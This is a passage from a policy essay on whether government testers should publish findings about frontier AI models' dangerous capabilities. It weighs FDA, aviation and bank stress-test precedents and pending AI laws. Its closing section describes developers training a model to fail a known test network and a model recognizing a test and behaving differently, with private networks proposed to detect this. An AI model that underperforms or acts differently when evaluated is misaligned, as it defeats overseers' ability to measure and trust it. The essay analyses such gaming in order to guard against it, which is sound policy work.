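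Publishing the letter promptly would give the public the tester's own account. The FDA has published a letter within about a day of sending it. If the AI tester did this on day 15, it would reveal a product that the developer had not yet announced, and might describe weak safeguards that the developer was about to replace. Waiting until day 24 doesn't harm customers, since they can't use the model before then. The security manager loses nine days of preparation, which is a real drawback. But the wait also gives the developer time to propose redactions, and Covington asked for about as long on behalf of its drug-company client. Such advance notice would delay the publication of a drug letter, but here the developer would get it during the existing wait before customers can use the model.

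Redaction would leave most of the letter intact. For example, the sentence "the model took over the network in nine of ten attempts" could stay, because it reveals no method and nothing the developer submitted in writing. Comments on the safeguards are harder to publish, because describing what a filter misses reveals both a company secret and a way to get past the filter.

The rule's main weakness is that whoever controls the agency can stop the letters. The FDA has apparently stopped them twice. CAISI has also stopped publishing, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

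The advisory committee rule is too slow to apply unchanged. The FDA's timetable starts 55 business days before a meeting, but the whole AI case lasts 24 days. A compressed version might consist of one document, published two days before release, in which the developer claims that its new safeguards are adequate and the tester replies that it has not tested them. No other rule puts the tester's caveat next to the developer's claim before anyone can use the model.

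However, an FDA committee advises an agency that can refuse to approve the drug. In the AI case, the developer has known about the finding since day 14 and makes the decision itself, so outsiders could get it to wait only by embarrassing it.

### Rules from aviation and banking

Under the aviation rule, the tester would publish a requirement in advance, perhaps that a model's safeguards must stop an ordinary user from getting the model to attack a protected network. Anyone could comment on the wording. Once the developer had strengthened its safeguards, the tester would announce that the model complied. The tester would never publish the finding, because the developer had resolved it before the compliance decision. Similarly, the FAA normally leaves issue papers about an aircraft unpublished after closing them.

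The tester also couldn't honestly give that verdict on day 24. It would first have to test the new safeguards or accept the developer's analysis of them, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's analysis of the 787 battery shows the risk of the second option. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the June executive order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". A bare verdict would give attackers very little information, but accepting it would require a good deal of that faith.

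A standard score would show whether other models pose the same danger. If two rivals' models also take over the network, the security manager has to prepare for a change across the industry, and a customer gains little by switching. But the tester would need to publish one score with the safeguards off and another with them on. A customer who saw only the first could wrongly avoid a model that is dangerous without its safeguards but has excellent ones, just as a reader who saw only Synchrony's loan losses would misjudge its capital.

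Small samples are another problem. If two models each have a true success rate of 80% and the tester gives each of them ten attempts, their scores will differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time. A table showing nine successes for one developer and seven for another would look like a ranking, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tester could fix this by running more attempts or by publishing ranges, as the European Central Bank has done for smaller banks.

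It is also unclear what the standard test would be. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. That objection seems too strong for cyberattacks, since UK AISI has run several models through the same simulated networks. It is more convincing for other dangers, such as a model evading its developer's control.

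Publishing the test method would help readers of a score understand what "strong defenses" meant and let outside experts object if the network was unrealistic, but it would not reveal the finding. The Fed publishes both its models and each bank's result, so the two rules can be used together.

### What AI laws already require

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model. It may redact the summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

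So on day 24 the public would get the developer's own summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it covers assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, and requires the developer to disclose only "the extent to which" outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently report that a government body had tested the model without reporting what that body found, unless the omission made the rest of the summary misleading.

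Incident-reporting rules would not require the finding to be made public either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state laws generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident, and taking over a simulated network harms nobody. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments this year, it resembles California's law in that the developer does the publishing and redacting, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has enacted a third law, and all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The findings in a frontier AI bill from the Illinois General Assembly state that not every developer's reporting has been consistent and sufficient,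 and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reports.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its riskiest models. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of a whole society. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

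The EU AI Act also lets the AI Office test a model itself, but does not require it to publish the result. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities". This wording is arguably broader than the American exemption for information "obtained from a person", because the AI Office obtains a score in carrying out its tasks even when it measures the score itself. A developer would therefore have a better argument for secrecy in the EU than in the US, if it could show that the score was confidential business information.

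### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text on disclosure is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. It would also require the developer itself to publish a report on each new model, at or before release. The report would have to include every catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework, with its results. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

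Two provisions would improve on the kind of company summaries drug regulators dealt with. First, a developer that redacts its report would have to explain the redaction and send an unredacted copy to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, so that someone in government could check what was missing. Second, a developer could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject the report has to cover, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. Penalties would run up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The false-impression rule addresses statements that are accurate but misleading, such as Anthropic's public remark about how much AI was speeding up its research.

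The provision would apply to the invented finding only if the government's test counted as an assessment under the developer's framework. The bill would require each framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess its risks. If the framework named the government tester as that third party, the developer would have to disclose the result on day 24. If it named a private firm, the developer could perhaps leave the government's result out. Adding one sentence to the bill to cover any government test would require disclosure in both cases.

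The grounds for redaction are also broad, and include protecting "risk-prevention mechanisms", which covers nearly everything a customer might want to know about the new safeguards. A developer could justify redacting how a filter is built on this ground, but it might also try to redact how many times the filter failed.

The bill would also require an annual audit of each large developer. The developer would have to publish the audit report in redacted form (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The audit would mainly check whether the company followed its own framework, so it resembles the expert panel's review of Boeing's processes more than a test of a particular product.

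The largest developers would also hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether their risk controls were adequate. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law because capabilities and good practice change. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a license, so two developers with different verifiers might publish results that nobody could compare. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by setting common minimum requirements for assessments.

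The July bill is still pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In November, Representative Trahan released a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws and would treat AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### Licensing and government evaluators

Two other proposals would change who tests AI models and who decides whether to release them. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The House's SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE the strongest of the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but point out that most of its measures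 would take 18 months to begin.

Sponsors of both bills talk about transparency without settling who would publish a finding. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises more transparency from the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that independent monitors inside AI companies could evaluate risks, report them and "ensure transparency". Reporting to an official does not make a finding public, as bank examinations show. Those examinations may be the closer precedent for SAFE's evaluators, since bank examiners also work with a company for long periods and see records they cannot publish.

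A 2025 Senate bill proposed a testing program at the Energy Department whose results would have had a narrower audience. The bill would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria set through the program. The results would have gone to developers as feedback and informed later rules, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that the program's purpose is to give Congress the evidence it needs for federal oversight.

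Writers who favor drug-style approval have reasons beyond disclosure. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider requiring a regulator's approval for each frontier model. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think simply copying drug approval would fit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can list the possible harms in advance. They expect better testing methods to remove some of these difficulties.

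Their doubts also apply to disclosure. A published approval can reassure people about harms that nobody tested for, as Dexia's passing result did shortly before the bank collapsed. A published finding about one network is a much narrower claim, so it is less likely to mislead.

### Testing without a decision

The FDA writes a rejection letter because it has to answer a company's application. The AI developer in the example doesn't apply for anything, so the tester could describe the result over the phone, leaving no document for anyone to publish or request.

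But events other than a refusal can also trigger a report. European law also requires reports on drug applications that companies withdraw, and the Fed publishes results on a schedule without rejecting any bank. A testing agreement could require a written finding at the end of every test, and its publication when the model goes on sale. In one respect this would work better than the FDA's letters, which cover only applications it turned down. Readers would also see results for models that did well, so they could tell how unusual nine successes in ten were.

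A licensing law such as MONITOR would create the missing agency decision. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give brief reasons when it denies a written application, so a rejected developer would receive something like a complete response letter. The Act does not require the agency to publish that letter. The FDA kept its old letters secret even though they contained detailed reasons, so a licensing law would need a separate clause on publication.

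### Access that a developer can end

A more serious difference is that the government has no legal power to demand a model. An AI developer that dislikes a published result can withhold its next model from testing, whereas a bank has to stay in the stress test. The government would then lose its early warning and the chance to alert hospitals and power companies before the model is released.

Secret testing protects the public if officials pass warnings on to the people who need them. If they do not, the public loses nothing it could have used when the tester loses access. Fear of losing access is therefore a reason to limit what the tester publishes, but a poor reason to publish nothing unless officials can point to something useful they did with the secret findings.

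A tester can also ask for very little, which in the example could be just the outcome, the conditions, the version and a statement of whether the company had asked for changes. Publishing a list of participating developers would reveal when one withdrew, and customers or investors might ask why. CAISI and UK AISI would have to adopt similar terms, because a developer that disliked publicity could otherwise choose the one that disclosed less.

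Access may also be less voluntary in practice than the agreements suggest. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, and report that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that refuses a government test under these conditions takes a political risk.

None of this replaces legal authority. In a September letter to Senate leaders signed by many advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Mandatory audits would remove companies' threat to withdraw, but would not give the public a right to the results. Congress would have to add that right separately, as it did for stress tests in the Dodd-Frank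 Act.

### Findings that could help an attacker

A detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone break into another, a risk that publishing a drug reviewer's criticism of a trial doesn't carry. The tester can avoid most of this risk by publishing how often the model succeeded, such as nine times out of ten, and withholding the method.

Staggering the disclosures can reduce the risk further. On day 14 the tester could privately warn the agencies that defend hospitals, banks and government networks. It could publish the outcome on day 24, after the developer had changed its safeguards, and describe any weakness in those safeguards once someone had confirmed the repair. Software researchers handle flaws in roughly this way, but here the developer has not removed the model's underlying ability to take over a network, so a criminal who later finds a new way around the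 safeguards can still use that ability.

These precautions do less good if the developer releases the model's weights. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, so a test with the safeguards off would reflect the product people have, and the developer could not repair copies already downloaded. The case for telling defenders early and warning the public before release would be much stronger. Even then, the tester would not need to publish the steps of the attack.

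A developer might also use security as an excuse to withhold the success rate, claiming that it would attract criminals, and a cautious official might agree. An agreement could prevent this argument by listing a few facts that the tester will always publish, including the success rate. A court weighing an Exemption 4 claim would probably also consider what the developer had accepted before the test.

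### Models that change after the test

Boeing has to show that each 787 matches an approved design, whereas an AI developer may adjust its model weekly. In the example, the developer changed the product between the test and the release. Carpenter and Ezell's point about defining the product applies directly, because a tester that publishes on day 24 is describing a slightly different product from the one customers can buy.

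Banks change too, but the Fed still publishes their test results. Its 2026 results described balance sheets that were nearly six months old. They were still useful because a bank's general condition rarely changes completely in that time, and readers knew the date of the balance sheets.

Something similar is true of the invented finding. A result with the safeguards off describes the underlying model, which will probably keep its ability to break into networks unless the developer retrains it. A result with the safeguards on can go out of date within hours. The tester should put a date and a version on both, but a reader can rely on the result with the safeguards off for much longer.

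The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", which includes releasing the weights or adding a feature if the change makes a fresh risk assessment necessary. This would cover big changes after release, but it might not cover a developer quietly loosening a filter because customers found it annoying. The simplest remedy is to require developers to tell the tester about any change that weakens a safeguard mentioned in a published finding, so that the tester can add a note to its report.

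### Few developers

The FAA can publish safety reports from airlines without naming the airline because there are many of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if the tester wrote that "one recent model" had taken over a hardened network, readers would guess which one. They might guess wrong and blame a competitor.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report, starting in 2028, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about safety incidents. The bill defines large developers as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $50 million. A useful account of an incident at one of them would often include enough detail to identify the company.

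Disclosures of test findings should name the company, as the FDA and the Fed do, and redact passages rather than its name. Naming the company also keeps readers from guessing the wrong one. The solution for voluntary reports of mistakes is less satisfactory, because some people will report only if they can stay anonymous. An AI version of the FAA's protected reporting programs would probably have to keep individual reports secret and publish little more than general lessons.

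A small industry also makes each detail more valuable to competitors, since the readers include a few companies able to act on it. This is a reasonable objection to disclosing training methods and safeguard designs, but a weak one to publishing a success rate on the day of release, because every rival can buy access to the model that day and start measuring its capabilities.

### Tests that developers can prepare for

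Banks that know the Fed's equations can choose loans that look safer under those equations than they are. An AI developer has a similar incentive to make its model look less dangerous. If the tester published the exact test network in advance, the developer could train the model to fail on it while leaving its general hacking ability intact. The model might also recognize the network and behave differently there.

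The Fed proposed fixing the date of each bank's balance sheet before publishing the draft scenario. An AI tester could take a similar precaution by taking a locked copy of the model before revealing anything about the network. The tester could describe the general kind of test in advance and let outsiders criticize it, but keep the particular network private until it was no longer being used for tests.

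Old networks would still be useful for detecting preparation. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts on a published network and nine times in ten on a private one that human experts consider equally hard. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester would have good reason to ask the developer how it trained the model.

This plan requires a steady supply of new networks, and Zero Energy took experts five months to build. But secrecy would not have kept it useful as a measure for long, because OpenAI's models quickly went from never beating it to beating it every time. Once every leading model can beat a network, testers can no longer use it to compare them, and they lose little by publishing it, provided the design does not help anyone attack a real company.
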